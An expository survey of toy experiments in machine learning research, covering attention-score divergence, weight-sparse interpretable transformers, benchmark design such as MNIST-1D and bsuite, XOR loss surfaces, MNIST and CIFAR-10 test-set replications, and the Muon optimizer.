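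One of these failures starts in the attention layers. To decide how much to draw on an earlier token, a layer multiplies a query vector q by that token's key vector k, giving the score

q·k / √d

where d is the length of the vectors. A softmax then turns the scores into shares. With two tokens, a gap of 1 between their scores gives the higher one 73 percent of the attention, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995 percent. If training doubles the size of both q and k, the scores quadruple, so they can grow quickly until each token attends to just one other and learning breaks down. Researchers had seen this in an image model with 22 billion parameters and fixed it by normalizing the queries and keys.

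Wortsman and colleagues found that small models fail in the same way as large ones if the learning rate is high enough. Without normalization, the highest learning rate that works falls as models grow. A researcher can therefore produce the failure by enlarging the model at a fixed learning rate or by raising the learning rate in a small model. The known fix worked in both cases, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

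They also found that every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had diverged, meaning its loss went up and stayed up. They plotted that score against model size, extended the curve, and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted one. In a separate test, they forced large scores on a network with 10 million parameters. When the scores reached about 10,000, the network did worse than a version with no attention. Because this test changed the scores directly, it is stronger evidence about the cause than the fact that the same fix works at both sizes.

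Wortsman and colleagues also used trends across model sizes to search for problems that were not yet well documented. One involved Adam, which divides by a measure of gradient size plus a constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the typical gradient shrinks to 10⁻⁸, the constant halves the step. The researchers noticed that gradients shrank towards this value as models grew. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ reduced the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate.

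Other researchers have since used this approach. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares fixes for another of these instabilities across seven learning rates and five model sizes, and relies on the earlier work for the link to large models. *MSign* (2026) reports training collapses at four model sizes and one fix that prevented them all. Training collapsed at around step 30,000 in a model with 5 million parameters, 50,000 with 40 million, 2,000 with 1 billion and 3,000 with 3 billion. The smaller models therefore predicted the kind of failure better than its timing.

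Wortsman and colleagues limited their claims to slow divergence. They mostly set aside sudden loss spikes, which training often recovers from and which other researchers attribute to a different process.

### Linking a simple network to an existing one

The experiments so far compare separate networks, or one network under different settings. Researchers can also train a simple network to work alongside a more realistic one.

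Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained Transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace how the model performs a task. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss.

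One circuit in a sparse model decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Studying the simple network thus suggested what to test in a more realistic one, although a dense model could also fail on long lists for some other reason.

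To connect the two kinds of model more closely, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing four-layer dense model. At each stage, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. The training objective favors accurate predictions when some stages run in one model and the rest in the other.

They used the bridges to change the dense model's behaviour. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records whether text began with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave the models text that began with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. They also tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with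 "while", and so end it with a colon. This worked too, but the effect was weaker.

These tests show that the dense model responds sensibly to a change designed in the sparse one, but not that it contains the same circuit, because the sparse model and the bridges were trained to match the dense model. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Comparing circuits directly is no easier. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained Transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs, at five levels of sparsity from fully dense to 90 percent zeros. The ten most important attention heads in the dense model overlapped heavily with those in the 75 percent sparse model. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the ties were broken at random. For example, if 128 heads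 all tied in both models, a program that always picked the first ten would make the models appear to share every important head, whereas random picks would share fewer than one on average. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to what chance would give.

Some properties of sparse models disappear before the models become fully dense. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a large share of individual weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones. This makes sparse models easier to study, but it is also one way they differ from the dense models they are meant to explain.

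### What a path can miss

Suppose a toy and its target differ in eight features, each of which is either simple or realistic. Changing one feature at a time from the toy to the target tests nine of the 256 possible combinations. The changes can be made in 40,320 different orders, and two orders can lead researchers to attribute the same effect to different features. This could happen even with the two-weight network, whose plateau disappears if either weight starts large, because researchers would attribute the disappearance to whichever weight they made large first.

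*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an interaction of this kind between vocabulary size and training length. The models learned to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. To test whether a model represented the rule itself, the researchers changed its internal activity at one token and counted how often its answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of only 100 symbols, models handled new examples correctly, but their answers rarely switched. When the researchers kept training long after performance levelled off, switching rose sharply even with small vocabularies. Someone who varied only the vocabulary could have missed this and concluded that a small one prevents models from forming the rule.

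Liu's one-at-a-time rule makes each step easy to interpret, but it needs to be supplemented with tests for interactions between features. With eight features, a researcher could train the original toy, a version with each feature changed alone, and a version with each pair changed together, for a total of 37 settings. This would reveal any interaction between two features when the other six keep their toy values, but not interactions that require changing three features together.

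Behaviour can also change smoothly between a toy setting and a realistic one under some conditions, but abruptly under similar ones. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained language models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. On clean text, with the standard learning rate, no runs diverged at any size. When they inserted random tokens into the text, some runs diverged. This happened more often in larger models, and depth mattered more than width. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 percent of runs when only 5 percent of its tokens were noise.

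The kind of noise also mattered. An earlier study had drawn random tokens from the whole vocabulary and found no divergence. Zhang and colleagues found that noise was most harmful when it repeated the same five tokens, and that the choice of tokens made little difference. Researchers who had only increased the amount of noise drawn from the whole vocabulary could have concluded that noisy data was safe.

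The warning signs of divergence also differed between high learning rates and noisy data. In these experiments, high learning rates caused divergence only in settings where the largest attention score passed about 4,000, whereas the threshold with noisy data was about 1,800. An engineer who relied on the threshold from the learning-rate experiments would miss runs that were about to fail because of noisy data.

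Even the most realistic experiment in a series may still be far from a frontier model. Refinetti and colleagues had not tested larger image collections or language. Gao and colleagues' dense model had four layers, and sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal ability, so they don't expect anyone to build a sparse model at the frontier. They suggest either building sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, which could show what kinds of circuit to look for in larger models, or linking sparse models to a frontier model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception. Wortsman and colleagues came closest to testing whether their results extend to larger models, because they predicted what a larger model would do and then trained it. But their largest model had 4.8 billion parameters, and extending the same curve to a model a hundred times larger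 would require the trend to hold beyond the range they measured.

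## What makes a good toy task?

Liu writes that the choice of toy setting depends entirely on the goal. A theorist proving a theorem needs a network and data simple enough to give solvable equations. An engineer choosing between two architectures can do without the equations, but needs a task on which the better architecture scores clearly higher. Someone testing an interpretability method needs a network whose workings people already understand, so they can check whether the method gave the right answer.

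### Knowing the right answer

In Part 4.1 of his series, Allen-Zhu trains networks on sentences from an artificial grammar. Nearby symbols aren't enough to identify the grammar rule that produced them, so the network has to infer the structure of the whole sequence. The trained network then generates new sentences, and a program checks whether the grammar allows them. Because Allen-Zhu wrote the grammar, he knows the true probability of each next symbol and can compare it with the network's prediction, which nobody can do for English.

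This is enough for comparing architectures, but not for testing an interpretability method. We can know the grammar without knowing how a network uses it, and networks that add numbers equally well can use different circuits. To test a method for finding mechanisms, researchers could set a network's weights by hand. For example, they know which weights make linear attention carry out a step of gradient descent, so they could check whether the method finds that step. The superposition toy is better suited to testing a method for finding features, because researchers choose the features and can count how many the method recovers. But a method that works on a tidy, hand-built network may still fail on a trained one.

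### Telling networks apart

On MNIST, a linear classifier gets 94 percent of test images right, while fully connected and convolutional networks both get more than 99 percent. The scores are so close to the maximum that they say little about what convolution adds. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, introduced a smaller dataset, MNIST-1D, that separates these networks much better. Each example is a sequence of 40 numbers instead of an image with 784 pixels. A short program generates it as follows:

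1. Take one of ten hand-made templates, each with 12 points, which look like the digits 0 to 9 when plotted.
2. Add 36 to 60 more points and shift the digit to a random position.
3. Change its scale, add random noise and add a sloping line, which has a similar effect to slanting a written digit.
4. Smooth the sequence, so that the noise forms bumps that are easy to mistake for parts of a digit.
5. Reduce the sequence to 40 points.

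Greydanus trained each network on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. He also made a version in which he shuffled the 40 points the same way in every example.

| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Human expert | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

The shuffled version shows that the convolutional network does so well because it detects patterns among neighbouring points. It loses its lead when shuffling destroys those patterns. The fully connected network treats all positions alike, so shuffling does not affect its performance. Shuffling is a useful control here, although shuffled pixels gave a misleading picture of forgetting in continual learning.

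Large gaps also take fewer runs to detect. Suppose that random starting weights make scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 26-point gap, like the one between the fully connected and convolutional networks, is then about nine times the uncertainty when comparing one run of each. For a 1-point gap to be even twice its uncertainty, researchers would need 32 runs of each network.

A task that distinguishes well between networks can still be a poor guide to how they perform on other data. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn a new activation function. The function clearly beat standard choices such as ReLU on MNIST-1D, but its final test loss was only average in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

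### Adjusting the difficulty

*Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (Beebe, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer convolutional designs matched or passed the human score. With its default settings, MNIST-1D is therefore becoming too easy to distinguish the best models, as MNIST already is. But researchers can change a few numbers in the program that generates the data to add noise or move the digits further, which they can't do with a fixed collection of images.

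Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) made adjustable difficulty an explicit requirement in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, a set of experiments for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They wanted each experiment to target one important issue, leave out confounding factors, challenge agents beyond the normal range, show how performance changes with the size of the problem, and finish within 30 minutes on a standard processor. Running the whole suite on one of their agents cost less than $6.

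In one memory experiment, an agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first step and must repeat it at the last. Osband and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 100 steps. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance after that. The limit was where they expected it, because training had passed error signals back through only 30 steps. Testing only at 20 steps would have missed this limit, while testing only at 40 would have suggested that the agent had no memory at all.

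Another experiment, called deep sea, tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns, and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Going right costs 0.01/N each time, but an agent that goes right at every step earns a reward of 1. An agent that only tries to avoid the small costs learns to go left, while an agent that moves at random reaches the reward with probability

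2^(−N)

In 10,000 attempts, the random agent would reach it about ten times if N is 10, but would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching it at all if N is 20. Osband and colleagues used sizes from 10 to 50, so they could distinguish systematic exploration from luck.

### Closing off shortcuts

An agent that happened to repeat one action could also solve deep sea without exploring if that action always moved it right. Osband and colleagues prevented this by randomly choosing, separately for each square, which of the two actions moves the agent right. These choices then stay fixed, so the agent can still learn them.

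Shortcuts are harder to spot in language. Allen-Zhu had to rule one out in the birth-year test, on which his linear models did badly. These alternatives to Transformers use less compute and compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size. The test states five people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asks for one of them. He always asked about the first person, because the last person's year is closest to the question and a model might copy it without checking the name.

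A popular earlier test hides an artificial sentence containing a "special magic number" in a long text. With about 500 tokens of text, every model Allen-Zhu trained scored at least 99.4 percent. On the birth-year task, Transformers still scored at least 99.5 percent with 500 tokens of unrelated text, but linear models scored between 72 and 98 percent. He attributes the difference to the artificial sentence standing out, so that a model can identify it as something to store, while a birth year looks like any other fact. This seems plausible, and he got similar results with other facts, such as cities and colleges.

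### Deriving a task from a measured gap

A toy task is more convincing if its designer can say which feature of the target it represents. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) studied gated convolutions, an alternative to attention that needs less compute and combines tokens using weights that don't depend on the text. In earlier work, these networks had perfectly solved associative recall, a toy task in which a network is given pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6 and must then give the number paired with one of the letters. Yet they predicted real text less well than attention did, and this discrepancy was the paper's starting point.

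Arora and colleagues pretrained 17 language models and looked for the tokens on which the gated convolutions fell behind. They focused on tokens that complete a pair already seen in the passage, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears for the second time, and excluded pairs so common in the training data that a model could have memorized them. These made up only 6.4 percent of all tokens but accounted for 82 percent of the gap on average. The share ranged from about 40 percent for a convolutional design without gating to 100 percent for some others.

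So gated convolutions were poor at recall in real text even though they had passed the toy task. That task had only one question, always in the same position, and often fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances, with a much larger vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall. For example, after the pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2, the network might have to recall the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn, which are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

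With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention networks 64 units wide solved the new task at every sequence length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed to be at least as wide as the sequence was long. The task also has a precise mathematical definition, so Arora and colleagues could prove that attention can solve it with a number of parameters that doesn't grow with sequence length.

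They then went back to real text and added attention to three layers of a gated-convolution model, but let the attention act only on tokens that had already appeared in the passage. As a control, they let it act on random tokens instead. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on the repeated pairs.

| Model | 125 to 168 million parameters | 354 to 365 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
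| Gated convolutions only | 8.68 | 5.98 |
| With attention on random tokens | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| With attention on repeated tokens | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Attention throughout | 2.16 | 1.98 |

Attention on random tokens helped the smaller model somewhat and the larger one not at all, while attention on repeated tokens closed most of the gap in both. This is good evidence that the gated convolutions fell behind because they were bad at recall. But the evidence covers only exact repeats, and Arora and colleagues note that language models also have to recall things expressed in different words.

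### Do toy scores predict performance at scale?

In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) tested this with six tasks. Three are versions of associative recall. In the other three, a network copies selected tokens, compresses a sequence into a single token, or memorizes fixed pairs. They scored 21 small architectures, averaging over different sequence lengths, vocabulary sizes and amounts of training data. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

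Poli and colleagues made a series of improvements to one architecture, Hyena. Versions that scored higher on the toy tasks also had lower perplexity on real text, at every computing budget. The relationship was noisier across different families of architecture. They found no relationship for the memorization task, perhaps because all the architectures did about equally well on it. A toy task can't predict which networks will do better elsewhere if they all get similar scores on it.

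This supports using toy tasks to choose which architectures to try at scale, but it doesn't show that the tasks measure what causes good performance. Some of the changes to Hyena, such as adding attention layers, might improve recall and perplexity for separate reasons. Architectures also rank differently when they are trained on individual bytes instead of the usual tokens. When Poli and colleagues trained models on bytes, Transformers did significantly worse than all the alternatives they tested. One toy score can't predict both the byte and token rankings, so the task's designer has to say which ranking the score is meant to predict.

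Allen-Zhu used his large runs to test whether Canon layers help Transformers, and also whether they let gated linear attention, a simple linear model, match a more elaborate one called Gated DeltaNet, as they had in his small tasks. He later trained improved versions of both linear models, with up to 8 billion parameters. With Canon layers, their averages on 13 benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, though the elaborate model kept a one-point lead on one benchmark, MMLU, at the largest size. Each large run cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as a small one, so even an imperfect prediction from small tasks can save a lot of money.

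He couldn't test his prediction that Transformers learn multi-step reasoning faster than linear models. In the simplest version of the task, a model first reads the birth years of three people. It then reads about three new people, but learns only whose birth year each of them shares, and must work out the year for one of them. Guessing gives 33 percent accuracy. Most models scored close to that, and even the Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50 percent.

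### When the criteria conflict

Allen-Zhu wants toy tasks to test broadly useful skills and require several stages of processing, but be solvable without writing out intermediate steps. He also doesn't want them to depend mainly on handling inputs longer than those in training. He rejects associative recall as too shallow because small networks solve it easily. *Zoology* does find recall useful, but it was comparing different networks from Allen-Zhu's. Recall with many questions separates attention from gated convolutions, but it can't separate two Transformers that both solve it perfectly.

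Allen-Zhu's task of following a chain of links can separate architectures. After training on chains of up to eight links, a standard Transformer almost always failed on chains of four, while one with Canon layers got more than half right at eight. But his birth-year test requires only shallow recall, and it separates even models with 8 billion parameters. So it seems wrong to require depth of every toy task. It matters more that the networks being compared don't all succeed or all fail.

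A toy task that makes differences between architectures easier to see can also be less like the training of large models. Allen-Zhu gives his small networks plenty of examples of each skill, including ones of intermediate difficulty, so that they learn skills that rarely emerge from web text. The results show, as he says, which architecture learns a skill faster from suitable data, but the order could be different with web text.

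A more realistic task can also give the researcher less control. Wikipedia text makes the birth-year test more natural, but nobody knows exactly which features of that text distract a model. In the artificial grammar, the researcher knows every rule but has to argue that the rules resemble those of a real language.

### Tasks chosen because they show an effect

One of Allen-Zhu's tasks measures how many facts a network can store. He shows the network each invented biography 100 times, because differences between architectures shrink after 1,000 exposures. This is a sensible way to study the differences, but it can't show how common they are, because he chose a setting where they are large.

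Deep sea raises a similar problem. Of the three agents that Osband and colleagues compared, only Bootstrapped DQN did well. Osband had led the work that introduced that algorithm, which was designed to explore efficiently. The experiment shows that the algorithm explores as intended, but it doesn't show that poor exploration is what holds agents back in other tasks.

Suppose one effect appears in only one of twenty reasonable tasks, and another appears in all twenty. A paper that reports a single task showing the effect would look the same in either case. Repeating the experiment with new random starting weights won't reveal the difference, because the effect will keep appearing in that task. To find out how general an effect is, researchers have to test it on tasks they chose for reasons other than showing it, preferably before seeing any results.

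Arora and colleagues also chose a task because it showed an effect, but they had already measured the effect in real text. Their evidence that recall matters for language comes from that measurement and from the models they modified afterwards. The toy task helped them work out why gated convolutions struggle with recall.

### Questions to answer before running a toy experiment

- What is the target, and which result would count against the claim about it?
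- Which right answers are known in advance: the labels, the best possible score or the mechanism inside the network?
- Do the rival explanations or architectures predict clearly different scores on this task?
- At what difficulty do all the networks succeed, and at what difficulty do they all fail?
- How could a network score well without the skill in question, and which control would reveal it?
- How much do scores vary between random starts, and is there enough money for the runs needed to see past that variation?
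- How many other tasks and settings did the researchers try first, and which untouched task will they use to check the result?

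## How did XOR, MNIST and CIFAR-10 become standard test systems?

Researchers started using XOR, a logic problem with four cases, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets because they were cheap and easy to get, not because they met a list of criteria. Others then used them to compare their results with earlier ones. The three became model systems, which are shared examples that a research community studies to learn about a wider class of problems.

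### The four points of XOR

XOR is short for "exclusive or". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear rule answers 1 whenever w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need

b ≤ 0,  w₁ + b > 0,  w₂ + b > 0  and  w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no linear rule works. One hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough:

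h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  and  output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved several limits on networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. One is that such a network can compute whether an odd number of its inputs are 1 only if at least one of its fixed units is connected to every input. XOR is the smallest case of this problem, with two inputs. The proof applies only to networks with one adjustable layer.

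In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used XOR to demonstrate backpropagation, the method for calculating how the loss changes with each weight in a multilayer network. The demonstration showed that gradient descent could find useful hidden units, not just that such units exist. It couldn't show that the network would do well on new data, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the network was trained on all of them.

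### Can training get stuck on XOR?

*Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) quotes James McClelland and Rumelhart as saying that one could "almost write a book" about solving XOR. Much of that book would cover local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. Rumelhart and his colleagues had occasionally seen training get stuck, and in 1989 Edward Blum argued that the standard network with two hidden units has local minima. Hamey proved in *XOR has no local minima* that it has none, by looking for ways training could escape from each suspected minimum.

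Some apparent traps are saddle points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction but the loss can still be reduced. For example, a network whose weights are all zero can output ½ for every XOR input. No linear rule has a lower squared error on XOR, but changing several of the network's weights together can still reduce its loss.

Part of the disagreement was about very large weights. The hidden units in these networks used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. If a unit's output is exactly 0 or 1 in several cases, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss in those cases. An output of exactly 0 or 1 requires infinite weights, and from any finite weights there is a downhill path to zero error. But a computer rounds numbers very close to 1 to exactly 1, so training can get stuck even though such a path exists. Experiments with higher numerical precision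 find fewer local minima, much as more precise arithmetic can prevent grokking from stalling.

Whether XOR's loss surface has local minima also depends on the network. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996) proves that a network with one hidden unit, and direct links from the inputs to the output, has no local minima with an error above zero. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), Mehta, Zhao and colleagues found local minima, and their number grew rapidly with the number of hidden units. This need not contradict Hamey, because Mehta and colleagues also varied a penalty on the weights, which changes the loss surface.

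These results are a poor guide to large networks. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) cites theoretical work on more complex problems in which local minima become less common as the number of dimensions grows. In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick found far more saddle points than local minima in the small networks they studied, which fits that theoretical work better.

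### XOR with a thousand inputs

Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*, used XOR to test how well networks classify new data. They replaced the four points with four clouds of random points and added many noise inputs, so that only the first two of D inputs carry the XOR pattern. They then compared a network with four hidden units to methods whose features stay fixed, as in lazy training.

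The network came close to the best possible accuracy with a number of examples proportional to D, while the fixed-feature methods needed a number proportional to D² to do better than guessing. With 1,000 inputs, ignoring constant factors, that is a thousand examples against a million. The difference arises because the two useful inputs are informative only in combination, and 1,000 inputs form about half a million pairs. A method with fixed features cannot concentrate on one pair, while the network can adjust its hidden units until they respond mainly to the two useful inputs.

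Kernel methods had recently come close to neural networks on some image benchmarks, which raised the question of whether networks succeed only where kernels do. The XOR clouds show that networks can succeed where kernels fail. It is unclear how much this matters for photographs, because Refinetti and colleagues chose a problem in which linear patterns are useless. Even on this problem, fixed features do well if the clouds are far enough apart.

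### How MNIST's test digits were lost and found

In the early 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a large collection of handwritten digits. Census Bureau employees had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the test digits, which were much harder to read. A model could therefore score poorly on the test just because different people had written the digits. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun made MNIST by mixing digits from both groups, with different students in the training and test sets. They shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, centred it in a 28-by-28-pixel image, and produced 60,000 images for each set. They then cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because computers were slow, and the other 50,000 were lost.

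In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the MNIST images. They started from a two-paragraph description of the processing in an old paper and a resampling program found in old code. They compared their images with the official ones, corrected their program and repeated this until the two sets were nearly identical. An early clue was that the lightest zero in their version matched the lightest zero in MNIST.

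Nobody had used the 50,000 recovered MNIST test digits in 25 years of experiments. If researchers had been choosing methods that happened to suit the official 10,000 test digits, those methods should do worse on the recovered ones.

| Method | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Fully connected network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
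| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5, an early convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |

Every method did slightly worse, but only the last two swapped places in the ranking. The gap between them was well within the margin of error both times.

Yadav and Bottou explain why rankings are more reliable than scores. Suppose one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170, with 160 of the errors in common. The shared errors don't affect the comparison, which depends on the 40 images that only the first gets wrong and the 10 that only the second does. The second classifier's advantage is still statistically significant after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons. The error rate is less certain, because even after correcting for only 50 experiments, the first classifier's true rate could be anywhere from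 1.5 to 2.5 percent.

Greydanus supports the comparison between MNIST and the fruit fly with a list of important ideas that he says began as MNIST experiments, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training. He also lists convolutional networks, but the paper he cites for them dates from 1989, about five years before MNIST existed. A list of successes can't show how often MNIST results carry over, because it leaves out the ideas that worked only on MNIST.

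Like a laboratory strain, MNIST has peculiarities that specialists come to know. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error had left its digits half a pixel off centre on average. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test. They also found that 48 Census employees wrote almost half of the official test digits, so neatly that these digits contribute little to the error rate.

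### A second test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 comes from a collection of 80 million tiny images that researchers had gathered by typing nouns into search engines. Its makers paid students to pick out clear examples of ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and kept 6,000 of each. By 2017 it was the second most common dataset, after MNIST, at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set of about 2,000 images from the same collection as the original dataset. They matched the original mix of search terms because classes can be narrower than their names suggest. For example, the most common term among the aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". One researcher selected images using the instructions given to the students who labelled CIFAR-10, and another checked them. No one ran a classifier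 on the images until the set was finished.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the study a year later. Accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images was 3 to 15 points lower than on the old ones.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
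| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Random fixed features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

The order of the models was almost the same on both sets, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points

Each point that later models gained on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted models to the particular images in the old set, those gains should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are probably slightly harder, although they tried to match the originals and couldn't identify what made them harder. They admit that reusing the old test set could still have lowered every model's accuracy by roughly the same amount, which wouldn't show in the ranking.

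Small choices in building a test set can have large effects. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, researchers made three test sets from the same pool of images. Every image was correctly labeled, and the sets differed mainly in how often hired workers had picked the images as examples of their class. Models' average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between the sets.

Whether the better models in the table look more robust depends on the measure. Their accuracy dropped less, but the best model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while that of the random features less than doubled. The gap between these two models also widened on the new images, from 12.8 to 22.4 points. Judging by the old test set alone would therefore have understated how far fixed features lagged behind the best networks.

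The two replications are evidence that rankings of similar models carry over to similar images. They don't show whether a method that works best on small photographs will also work best on text, because every model was trained on the original data and tested on nearly the same task.

### From a three-second contest to large language models

The Muon optimizer is a recent method that did make that move. It came out of contests to train a network to a fixed standard as fast as possible. One of these began with DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that ran from 2017 to 2020 and set a target of 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan (2024) reached that target with a network of about 2 million parameters. The best result in 2011 was 80.5 percent, from a method that used 26 times as much computation.

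This speed lets researchers detect very small effects. To confirm an improvement of 0.02 points, they need about 133 runs, because accuracy typically varies by 0.14 points from run to run. Those runs take 11 hours with a standard five-minute recipe and just over seven minutes with Jordan's.

Muon reduced the CIFAR-10 record from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. In October 2024 it also made training 35 percent faster in a similar contest for small language models. It works on whole matrices of weights. Gradient descent produces an update matrix, which can be broken down into separate directions, each with a size. A few directions are usually much larger than the rest. Muon makes all the sizes roughly equal by applying this formula to them five times:

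x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

For example, two directions with sizes 0.9 and 0.01 after initial scaling end up at 0.68 and 0.70. The usual explanation is that the small directions matter for learning and ordinary updates neglect them. In the code for *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends Muon only for the matrices and filters inside a network, and AdamW for the rest.

It was unclear whether Muon would work for models with billions of parameters. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. They made three changes.

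1. **Weight decay.** Some weights kept growing until 16-bit arithmetic could no longer represent them precisely enough. The original Muon had no weight decay. In a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without it started faster but lost ground later, while Muon with it beat AdamW.
2. **Step size.** For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change in a weight is 1/√max(A, B). This is 0.031 if the longer side is 1,024, and 0.008 if it is 16,384. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2√max(A, B), so that the typical change was always 0.2, close to AdamW's. They could then reuse settings that they had tuned for AdamW.
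3. **Distributed computation.** AdamW treats each weight separately, so engineers can divide the work among many processors. Muon needs the whole matrix. Liu and colleagues wrote a version that collects the pieces, computes the update and keeps only the part that each processor needs.

With these changes, Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss, in models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. The fitted loss curves fall slightly faster for AdamW, with an exponent of 0.054 against 0.052. If those exponents are exact, Muon would need about 67 percent as much computation as AdamW after a thousandfold increase in scale. Rounding could account for much of the difference between the exponents, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that the saving stays at one half.

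Liu and colleagues then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. After 1.2 trillion tokens, they compared it with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. Moonlight scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test, but only 60.4 against 60.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and it did worse on one reasoning test. A public model that they fine-tuned with Muon scored 85.8 on school mathematics problems, against 89.8 with AdamW. The speed contests couldn't have revealed this weakness in fine-tuning, because every run in them starts from random weights.

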